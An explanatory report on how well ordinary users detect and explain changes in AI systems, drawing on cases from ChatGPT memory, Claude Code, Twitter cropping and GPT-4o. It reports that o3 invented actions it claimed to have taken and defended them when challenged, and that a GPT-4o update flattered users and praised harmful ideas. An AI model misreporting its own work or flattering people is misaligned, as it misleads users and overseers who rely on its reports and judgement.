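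Some of the notes ChatGPT saved were intimate. Dash and colleagues used an AI model to sort them and found that 52% contained psychological information, such as what a person wanted, believed or felt. For example, ChatGPT noted that one user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". About 35% of participants had health information in their notes, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless asked. These percentages are approximate, since the AI model and human reviewers often disagreed about which notes contained personal data. Most of the notes (84%) reflected what the user had written, so inaccuracy was less of a problem than people not expecting the notes to exist.

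The analysis covers saved memories, which ChatGPT writes during a conversation. In June 2026, OpenAI began to introduce a system that relies more on a background process, which combines information from many chats and updates it over time (OpenAI's *Dreaming*). For example, it can change a planned trip to a past one after the date passes. This may make the memories more accurate, but it also makes them harder to trace. A user who sees a new note right after typing something can guess where it came from, but she is less likely to manage this if the system assembled the note later from a dozen conversations.

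OpenAI provides a summary that users can read and correct, and may list the sources that contributed to a reply. OpenAI says both may be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users who allow Claude to remember sensitive topics see a notice each time it saves something about one.

### Why talking to a chatbot misleads

TikTok users may need to count hundreds of videos to detect the effect of a button. The woman in Melbourne sees the effect of her correction within seconds, and the chatbot may get every tablespoon right for the rest of the conversation. However convincing this looks, it doesn't show that the chatbot has learned anything lasting, because she would see the same thing if the correction disappeared when she closed the window. She can't find out by continuing the conversation, just as the earlier viewer couldn't find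 out how her feed would respond to a skip by watching more cooking videos.

A chatbot may tell a user that it has learned something or will remember it. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce such a statement whether or not the product has saved anything. If the statement is equally likely in both cases, it should not change the user's estimate of whether anything was saved.

Models can also describe their own actions wrongly. O'Brien and colleagues quote an analysis which found that o3, an OpenAI model, often invented actions it claimed to have taken and defended the inventions when users challenged it. They also describe a user whose chatbot had said a task would take several weeks. The user came back weeks later to ask how the task was going.

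A model is an especially unreliable source on whether the company will use a conversation to train its successor, because that depends on the user's settings and on what the company later decides to do with the data. Unless the company puts this information in the model's input, the model can only produce a plausible answer. That answer may also be outdated if the model was trained on documents about the product that predate a policy change.

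Questions about memory are easier for a chatbot to answer, because it can repeat any stored notes that are in its prompt. OpenAI suggests that people ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. If a user has mentioned Australian tablespoons before and the chatbot's reply mentions them in a new conversation, that is fairly good evidence that the system has stored something. A reply that leaves them out is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the system may not have retrieved every note.

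The companies' descriptions add to the confusion. OpenAI writes that memory helps ChatGPT "learn your preferences", and elsewhere that the models improve through training on conversations. Anthropic describes Claude with memory as a collaborator that "builds understanding over time". These descriptions reasonably reflect what a user experiences, but she can't tell from the word "learn" whether the company has written a note about her or changed the model that everyone uses.

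### What users get right

The people who confused memory with training were right that the two are connected and that companies use conversations to train later models. OpenAI describes memory and training as separate settings, but when training is on, the company may train on remembered information as well as chats. A note that ChatGPT saved to personalise one woman's recipes could therefore end up in the training data for a model that other people use.

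Some users mistakenly believed that the shared model changes when a chatbot stores a memory. A person who believes this might correct a chatbot and expect her sister to get the right answer from it the same evening. The correction could only reach her sister through a later model, and even that model might not have learned from it.

The belief that a chatbot looks things up in a database is also less wrong about the product than about the model. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that models "do not store text like a database". But a chatbot with memory does store text about its user and retrieve it later, and some chatbots search documents or the web before replying. A user who deletes a saved memory is mostly right to expect the chatbot to stop using it, but wrong to assume that the deletion also changes a model the company has already trained on the same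 information.

Some of the distrust was reasonable too. One of Zhang's participants doubted that deleting a memory removed it from the company's database, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Even a user who understands ChatGPT's memory well may soon be wrong about it, because OpenAI changes how it works. Saved memories date from April 2024. A year later, OpenAI added the first version of the background process, and the 2026 update relies on it much more. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum called *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user described the latest change as "really disruptive". This user had understood the old system well enough to use saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", a stable list of instructions for ChatGPT to follow, and had chosen the product partly because of them.

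## Users' reports that Claude Code had got worse

In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic disputed the most serious accusations, but then confirmed that it had made three mistakes. The episode is a natural test of whether people can detect a change in an AI system and name its cause.

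Many of these users were professional programmers, and some worked in AI, so they were not lay users in the usual sense. But none of them could see how the service worked internally. They could also spot mistakes more easily than most chatbot users can, because a mistake in a program often shows when it runs. People with less training would probably have noticed fewer problems.

### Three changes in seven weeks

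Anthropic explained the three changes on April 23, 2026, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. All of them were in the software around the model, and the model's weights stayed the same.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how much reasoning Claude writes before it answers, from high to medium. More reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer, and some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. After the change, users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could restore the old setting with a short command, and Anthropic added notices about it, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic says it reversed the change on April 7. According to VentureBeat, the list of updates for that day mentions only business customers and people using an API key, so some individual subscribers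 may have waited longer.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. The bug caused the software to delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing, and users found it forgetful, repetitive and odd in its choice of tools. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing work they had already done on the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

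On April 16, Anthropic instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final reply, because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but the instruction made Claude's code worse. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

### Noticing the decline and explaining it

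The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who posted an analysis of 6,852 session logs on GitHub on April 2. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that, in her analysis, the number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. This is better evidence than a general impression because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or mood, although the work Claude was doing might also have changed. Few users could have made the same comparison, since Claude Code deleted its logs after 20 days by default.

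The analysis also estimated that Claude's reasoning had shrunk by about 67% by late February, but that figure is less reliable. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a new setting had probably distorted the analysis by hiding the reasoning from the logs without reducing it. He added that since February 9 the model had adjusted the length of its own reasoning, which could have had a real effect. Any decline in February came before the three mistakes that Anthropic later confirmed, so those mistakes cannot explain it.

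In the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, one user compared a week of their own messages with the three weeks before and found that they were swearing about twice as often. They wrote, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has."

The table compares what users reported and suspected with what Anthropic later said.

| Users' report or theory | Anthropic's account |
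|---|---|
| Claude Code had become less capable | Confirmed |
| It was reasoning less | Confirmed for people on the default setting from March 4 |
| It forgot things and repeated itself | Confirmed, and due to the bug |
| Usage limits ran out faster | Probably due to the bug, though Anthropic had also tightened some limits |
| Anthropic had secretly weakened the model | Denied; it had announced the lower default inside the program |
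| Claude reasoned less when demand was high | Denied |

Users were right about most of the symptoms but less accurate about the causes. The best explanations came from people who had logs. One user examined nearly 120,000 requests and inferred that Claude Code had begun to keep reusable text for five minutes instead of an hour. Anthropic confirmed making the change on March 6 but denied that it was a regression. Users can therefore sometimes identify a hidden mechanism from outside, but this user had far more evidence than an ordinary conversation provides.

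The theory that Anthropic was saving computing power is harder to judge. Lower effort does use less computing power, so these users were partly right about the effect. They disagreed with Anthropic about its motive, for which the only direct evidence is the company's own account. Anthropic says it wanted to make Claude Code faster and help users stay within their limits, and that it never intentionally degrades its models.

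Users had reasons for suspicion. On the day the bug appeared, Anthropic said it was tightening usage limits at busy times "to manage growing demand". InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who called speed a "convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions. But the bug made the servers do extra work, so it would have been a poor way to save money.

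Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden restrictions that made it less effective at some requests about building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that people learned of the restrictions from a 319-page safety document. They had not discovered them by using the model, but they had only had a few days to do so. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restrictions visible. The restrictions were meant as a safeguard, so they are not evidence that Anthropic weakened Claude Code in the spring to save computing power. But they show that users cannot rule out a deliberate, hidden change just because it would hurt the company's reputation.

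### Why the cause was hard to find

The three changes affected different people at different times. Someone who had set effort to high and started a new session for each task could have avoided the first two. In the Hacker News discussion, several people said they had seen no decline and credited their careful way of working. One team always had Claude do its research and planning first, which may well have made up for weaker reasoning. But others may have avoided the bug only because they never came back to an idle session.

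Some users who noticed a problem blamed themselves, as some Nest owners had. One had assumed that their expectations had risen or that they were giving Claude poor information. Claude kept telling another user to stop for the night, and that user thought it had been a mistake to tell Claude their deadline.

Anthropic also had trouble identifying the problems. It began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. Even with full access to the code, engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause.

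The testers also treated long breaks as unusual, but they were common for the programmer Simon Willison. He had 11 sessions open that he had left for at least an hour, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones (Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*), so a user like him would have encountered the bug often.

Regular testing from outside does not solve this problem. The company MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and publishes the results. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the success rate has to be about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant over 50 tasks, 4.8 points over 350, and 2.3 points over 1,400. If the brevity instruction lowered the rate by three points, the tracker would need about 850 tasks, or 17 days, to detect it, but Anthropic withdrew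 the instruction after four days.

A test made of short, separate tasks would probably never trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's break, however many tasks it included. The tracker that one commenter cited in April as evidence that nothing was wrong was a test of this kind. Users collectively covered many more situations than the tests did. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because people sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. It does not say whether Laurenzo's analysis was among these reports.

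### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had confirmed a similar set of complaints the year before. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the way its servers ran the models:

- From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
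- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- A software update at about the same time exposed a fault in how the servers chose each word. They sometimes ignored the most probable one, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so one person could keep getting bad responses while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

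The timing of the complaints is good evidence that users were noticing a real problem. Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, the day Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, so they relied heavily on what users chose to report. In its log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

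Users were less accurate about the cause. They suspected that Anthropic was limiting Claude's performance or had quietly switched models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic said that the faults were the only cause and that it never lowers quality because of demand. As in 2026, outsiders had no evidence for this beyond Anthropic's own statement.

The stated causes in 2025 and 2026 were quite different, yet many users blamed a shortage of computing power both times. This suggests that they were relying on what they already believed about AI companies, much as people who could not work out a feed's ranking tended to assume it was based on engagement. A shortage is a reasonable guess when a service is growing fast, but it could explain almost any decline, so it does little to identify the cause of a particular one.

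### Complaints that nobody confirmed

These two incidents may make users look more reliable than they are, because complaints are usually much better documented when the company finds a fault. Anthropic found faults in both cases and published the details, as OpenAI did after users complained in 2025 that its GPT-4o model had become too flattering.

Suppose a hypothetical service has a serious fault in 10 months out of 100. Users complain loudly in 8 of those months, but also in 27 of the 90 months without a fault. Only 8 of the 35 months with loud complaints, or 23%, would then have a real fault. A list of confirmed cases would include only those 8, so users would seem to be right every time.

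Nobody has the real figures, but some claims of decline have failed when people checked them. On April 12, 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a set of tests for AI models, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. The model's accuracy on a test for invented information had dropped 15 points in about a week. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the new one from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented answer. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the company's three mistakes was in effect that day.

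Other measurements are hard to reconcile. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites figures from the security company Veracode that show almost no decline. Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of Veracode's tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

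In 2024, users complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse. According to The Decoder, Anthropic investigated, found no widespread problem and said it had not changed the model or the system that ran it. Anthropic had also denied similar complaints that April, yet some users later said performance had returned to normal. If Anthropic was right, these users perceived a decline and a recovery that did not happen.

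One possible reason is that people get used to what a model can do and start to notice its flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions this theory as an explanation for the complaints about Claude Code. Willison favoured it in 2023, when people were saying that GPT-4 had got worse, but in 2026 he wrote that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems".

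The 2023 debate produced an early attempt to measure such changes. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. In one test, the models had to say whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March but made almost no difference in June. With GPT-3.5, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in March and raised it by 15.8 in June.

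Some users took the study as proof that GPT-4 had declined. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model may still have an ability that it no longer shows in response to a particular prompt. They also found that the original test used only prime numbers. In their analysis, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither was working out the answer. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tested composite numbers.

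A later version of the study, which also includes composite numbers, reports that GPT-4 got most numbers of both kinds right in March. The two teams therefore disagree about how good GPT-4 had been, but both found that its behaviour had changed. A user whose usual prompts stopped working would reasonably feel that the model had got worse, even if slightly different wording would have restored the old results. Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

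Users may be right that a tool has got worse even when the company that makes it finds no major fault. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its rival to Claude Code. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports no single large problem but several small ones, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug, affecting less than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and more of their sessions ran so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made it less accurate. Someone who worked this way could have seen a real decline without any change to the model.

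The investigation also missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user called johnzfitch describes tracing it to a security change that OpenAI released on October 1, 2025, a month before it published its findings. The user reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with measurements and steps to reproduce the fault, and a fix followed the next day. The user could name the cause because OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex program that runs on people's computers.

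## What non-experts can be relied on to oversee

Unlike the user who traced the Codex fault, most people who oversee AI systems cannot read the program's source code. Companies still rely on them whenever they put a thumbs-down button under an answer or ask an employee to check an automated decision. How much these people can contribute depends on which task they are given.

| Job | Example | What the person has to know |
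|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Telling a company that its software crops Black people out of photos | What the system did, and why that is a problem |
| Rating | Giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up | Whether this answer is good, including the parts that are hard to check |
| Steering | Using ratings to make a chatbot less wordy | How the system will use the ratings, and what else they will change |
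| Vouching | Declaring that a care robot has learned to sort medicines | How the system will behave in situations that nobody has tried |

A user may give a thumbs-up only to show that she liked an answer, while the company also uses that rating to train its model.

### Reporting: the photos that Twitter cropped

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when a photo showed a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, the site's preview seemed to favour the lighter-skinned one. They posted test images and built on each other's results. Researchers call this everyday algorithm auditing, in which people find and investigate a system's harmful behaviour through ordinary use.

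One user pointed out that single examples could not prove a general bias. In another user's 92 trials with a standard set of face photos, the system favoured Black faces.

Twitter's researchers then ran a much larger test (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021, *Image Cropping on Twitter*). Twitter's model scored each point in a photo by how likely people were to look at it, and the software centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. For each pair of groups, the researchers joined two random celebrity photos, one from each group, and recorded which photo contained that point, repeating this 10,000 times. If the model favoured neither group, the point would fall in each group's photos half the time. Going by the figures in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*, it fell in the white person's photo about 54% of the time and in the woman's about 58%.

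The users were right about the racial disparity, though it was too small for any of them to measure alone. Distinguishing 54% from an even split with reasonable confidence requires about 625 random pairs, so 92 trials were far too few.

Some users also complained that the software tended to crop pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their faces, but this complaint did not hold up as well. Yee and colleagues ran what they call a preliminary check on 100 photos of each gender and found at most three in each set where the crop missed the head. In those cases, the model had picked out things like the number on a sports jersey.

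Nobody established the cause of the racial disparity. The preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers scored each photo separately instead of joining them, so the rest of the picture evidently affected the result. Many of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which make lighter skin stand out. The user's 92 trials had white backgrounds, which might explain their opposite result. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the disparity.

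According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, the company had compared Black and white faces before it introduced the software but had not published its method. After the second round of tests, its director of software engineering wrote that "not everything on Twitter is a good candidate for an algorithm", quoted in the BBC's *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI*. Users prompted this rethink without knowing how the model worked.

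### What else users find

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people find harmful behaviour in search engines, feeds and other systems by asking 23 people to look for it. Over two weeks, 22 of them submitted 160 reports. Of these, 74 were about problems they came across in everyday use, and 86 were about problems they found by searching for them. Participants often drew on their own experiences when deciding where to look. For example, a plus-size participant noticed which body types were missing from pictures of groups.

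Only 77 of the reports both connected the problem to an algorithm and described it as harmful, though the researchers had encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about. Ten participants said it was hard to tell whether a bias existed. Small groups later discussed some of the reports and identified missing information. One group, looking at a complaint that YouTube mostly recommended videos about male game developers, wanted to know the user's search history and whether personalised adverts were on.

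Users can also miss a problem because they take the system's output as evidence about the world. One participant saw mostly women in a set of search results and concluded, "I guess it's a predominantly women's field." Seven of the 23 participants reasoned in roughly this way. Users can report a distorted result only if they have some idea, from another source, of what an undistorted one would look like.

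Better tools can help non-experts audit AI systems. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that guides them through forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence and presenting it. A group of non-experts used it to examine Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is. They found the problems that experts already knew about and some that nobody had flagged, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Researchers have since worked on tools for personalised feeds too, as in *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024).

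### Rating and steering: ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it praise almost any idea a user had, including harmful ones. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it described how that feedback entered the training.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

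This can happen even if everyone rates honestly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an accurate but critical reply scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a tenth of the total, the critical reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up four-tenths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI's accounts do not include the real weights. Someone who pressed thumbs-up because she enjoyed a reply could not have seen the weight given to ratings, or known that her press would help make the model more flattering for other people.

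OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's flattery. The company's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide whether to release a model measured it. In an A/B test, which compares users' responses to different versions, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

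OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained about the chatbot's tone, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that AI experts and former executives had also raised concerns. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first.

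Users' ratings had helped make ChatGPT flatter people, a problem that users' complaints then exposed. One explanation is that users rate one reply at a time, and praise is pleasant the first time. Flattery becomes obvious only after a person has seen the chatbot admire several of her ideas, including a bad one. This fits OpenAI's remark that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The complaints may also have come from people who hadn't given the ratings, since only a few of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users took part in the test.

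The people who trained Ho's virtual dogs could at least see when their praise led a dog to walk in circles, but a ChatGPT user sees the effect of her rating, if there is one, only after the company has combined it with other users' ratings and released a new model.

### What the buttons let people express

A thumbs-up also carries very little information, because it does not show whether the user liked an answer for being correct, kind or short. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback features and surveyed 526 of its users in May 2023. About 76% had used the thumbs buttons, and 29% had written a comment. The survey sought out people who had given feedback, so these figures are too high for users in general.

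The interface did not let users change their feedback after submitting it or discuss it with other users. Someone who grew tired of compliments, for example, could not take back a thumbs-up she had given one earlier. Users could say more in comments, but they mostly wrote about performance, and concern about a social or ethical problem was the least common of the listed reasons for commenting. Only 11% of the 152 people who had written comments had heard back from OpenAI.

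Even so, about 78% of respondents agreed that they could evaluate systems such as ChatGPT and give feedback on them. They may have been able to judge individual answers, but most had no way of finding out what their feedback did. By May 2024, OpenAI had added a list of reasons to choose from after a thumbs-down, and it sometimes asked users to pick the better of two replies. Both changes give OpenAI more information about what a user thinks of an answer without showing the user how OpenAI will use it.

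### Vouching: from one answer to the next

Nobody can test a general-purpose chatbot on everything, so a person who vouches for one has to generalise from the answers she has seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

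For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When their estimates did change, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. Mistakes were more likely than correct answers to change people's minds. After seeing a model correctly answer a question about who was playing which position in a football team, people became more confident that it would get a nearly identical question right, but it got that question wrong.

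The researchers used these patterns to estimate what people would believe about eight real models, and scored each belief against the model's actual answer:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will be right. A larger α (alpha) makes the model's wrong answers count for more. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever she thought it more likely than not to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who would need to be 99% sure, perhaps for medical advice. The researchers then rescaled the average so that a perfect set of beliefs would score 1.

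GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) with α at 1, but the worst (0.379) with α at 99, where mistakes count more heavily. Even the much smaller Alpaca scored higher there (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

The evidence for ranking the models this way is weak, because the gap is small and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is more worrying that people would have given all eight models a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering the questions that the models got wrong. This follows from the models' scores of about 0.38, because at an α of 99 the score depends almost entirely on those questions.

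A more capable model can be less useful if its abilities are harder to guess. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user realises that the first can do only arithmetic, but trusts the second with all mathematics. She asks the first model only arithmetic questions, so it gets them all right. If she asks the second equal numbers of questions about arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets a third of them wrong.

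### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People may misjudge a model because they expect it to struggle with the same things they do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants still expected it to do worse on them. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

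In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each type. Giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving them all to the AI.

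When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it all the work and 55% divided the work correctly. When it was presented as a plain black box, 15% gave it all the work and 73% divided it correctly. Many people can therefore learn an AI's unfamiliar pattern of strengths if they get immediate feedback on 60 decisions, but about a quarter of the black-box group and nearly half of the other group still failed to divide the work correctly.

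Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, but one about baby food is also strange. Of the people who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless. Dewey was usually helpful, so those who turned it down may have missed useful advice. Strange mistakes were a poor guide to this chatbot's quality, but that may not be true of other chatbots.

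In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 for each correct diagram it produced. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

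These participants had seen a summary of the tool's failures, and either pattern was easy to spot, so they may have had less need to rely on their ideas about people. They bid less when the tool failed more often, averaging $0.27 after one failure and $0.21 after five. But if the tool's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, a chance to win $0.50 is worth 20 cents less, which is more than three times the drop in bids. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so.

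Two other studies suggest that people think AI is more uniform in its abilities, or more like humans, than it is. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on someone's behalf, and their predictions were closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

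All these experiments used systems that stayed the same, but a system that learns may change after the person vouching for it has tested it. People who taught Huang's sorting robots without feedback could not even tell a capable learner from one that could never learn the rule.

### Does poor understanding disqualify lay overseers?

One argument against lay oversight is that a system that learns may behave well today and badly next month. An overseer has to anticipate such changes, which requires knowing what the system learns from and how it updates. People can rarely work this out from interaction alone. A company that relies on them anyway gets false assurance that the system is safe, and may be able to blame them when things go wrong.

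People can judge results without understanding the mechanism. Twitter's users did not know how the cropping model worked, and ChatGPT's users did not know about the new reward signal, but both groups noticed real problems that the companies' own tests had not prevented. Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to prevent such problems, since OpenAI's staff knew how they had trained GPT-4o and released it anyway.

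This reply is convincing for reporting. It works for rating when the rater can check the answer, as a programmer can by running code, but less well when a wrong answer looks as good as a right one. It also applies only when there is a result to look at. For example, the Facebook users who thought their friends had stopped posting could not complain about posts they never saw.

The reply is weaker when people want to steer a system. A person may judge an answer correctly and still not get the change she wants, because that depends on what the company does with her judgement. If the company has designed its training around the way people give feedback, as COACH's designers did for robots, she needs to know less about how the system learns, but its designers have to understand it.

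The reply fails when a user vouches for a system, because vouching depends on results that have not happened yet. She can honestly say that the system did well on the cases she tried. To say more, she needs a reason to think other cases are similar, and the experiments on generalisation suggest that her intuition is a poor reason.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to do more than judge a system's results, but not to understand its full mechanism. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, so it excludes most everyday feeds and chatbots. Developers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and interpret their output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard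 or reverse a decision and stop the system, and should be aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much.

Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, rather than leave it to lay users. Article 14 does not explicitly require these overseers to know how a system updates. Article 15 makes developers responsible for reducing the risk that a system which keeps learning will be trained on its own biased output. This division of labour is sensible, but overseers who have to understand a system's limitations will still need to know when an update changes them.

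Under the Act's original schedule, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. As of late 2026, companies must already comply for most high-risk systems unless the postponement has taken effect.

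### Four ways to help

**Change logs** tell users when a system changed, which helps them connect a new problem with its cause. OpenAI did not announce its April GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. But a company can list only what it knows. OpenAI could not have warned users about flattery it had not recognised, and Anthropic could not have listed the bug in Claude Code before finding it. Announcements may also lead people to notice changes that are not there, as the students with the supposedly intelligent mouse did.

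**Visible memory** helps a user find out whether a change in a chatbot's behavior affects only her. OpenAI says that memory made its chatbot's flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect. A user who could read her stored notes might find one that invited praise, delete it and see whether the tone changed. If the tone stayed the same, the cause was probably elsewhere, but the notes would not show what happened in training.

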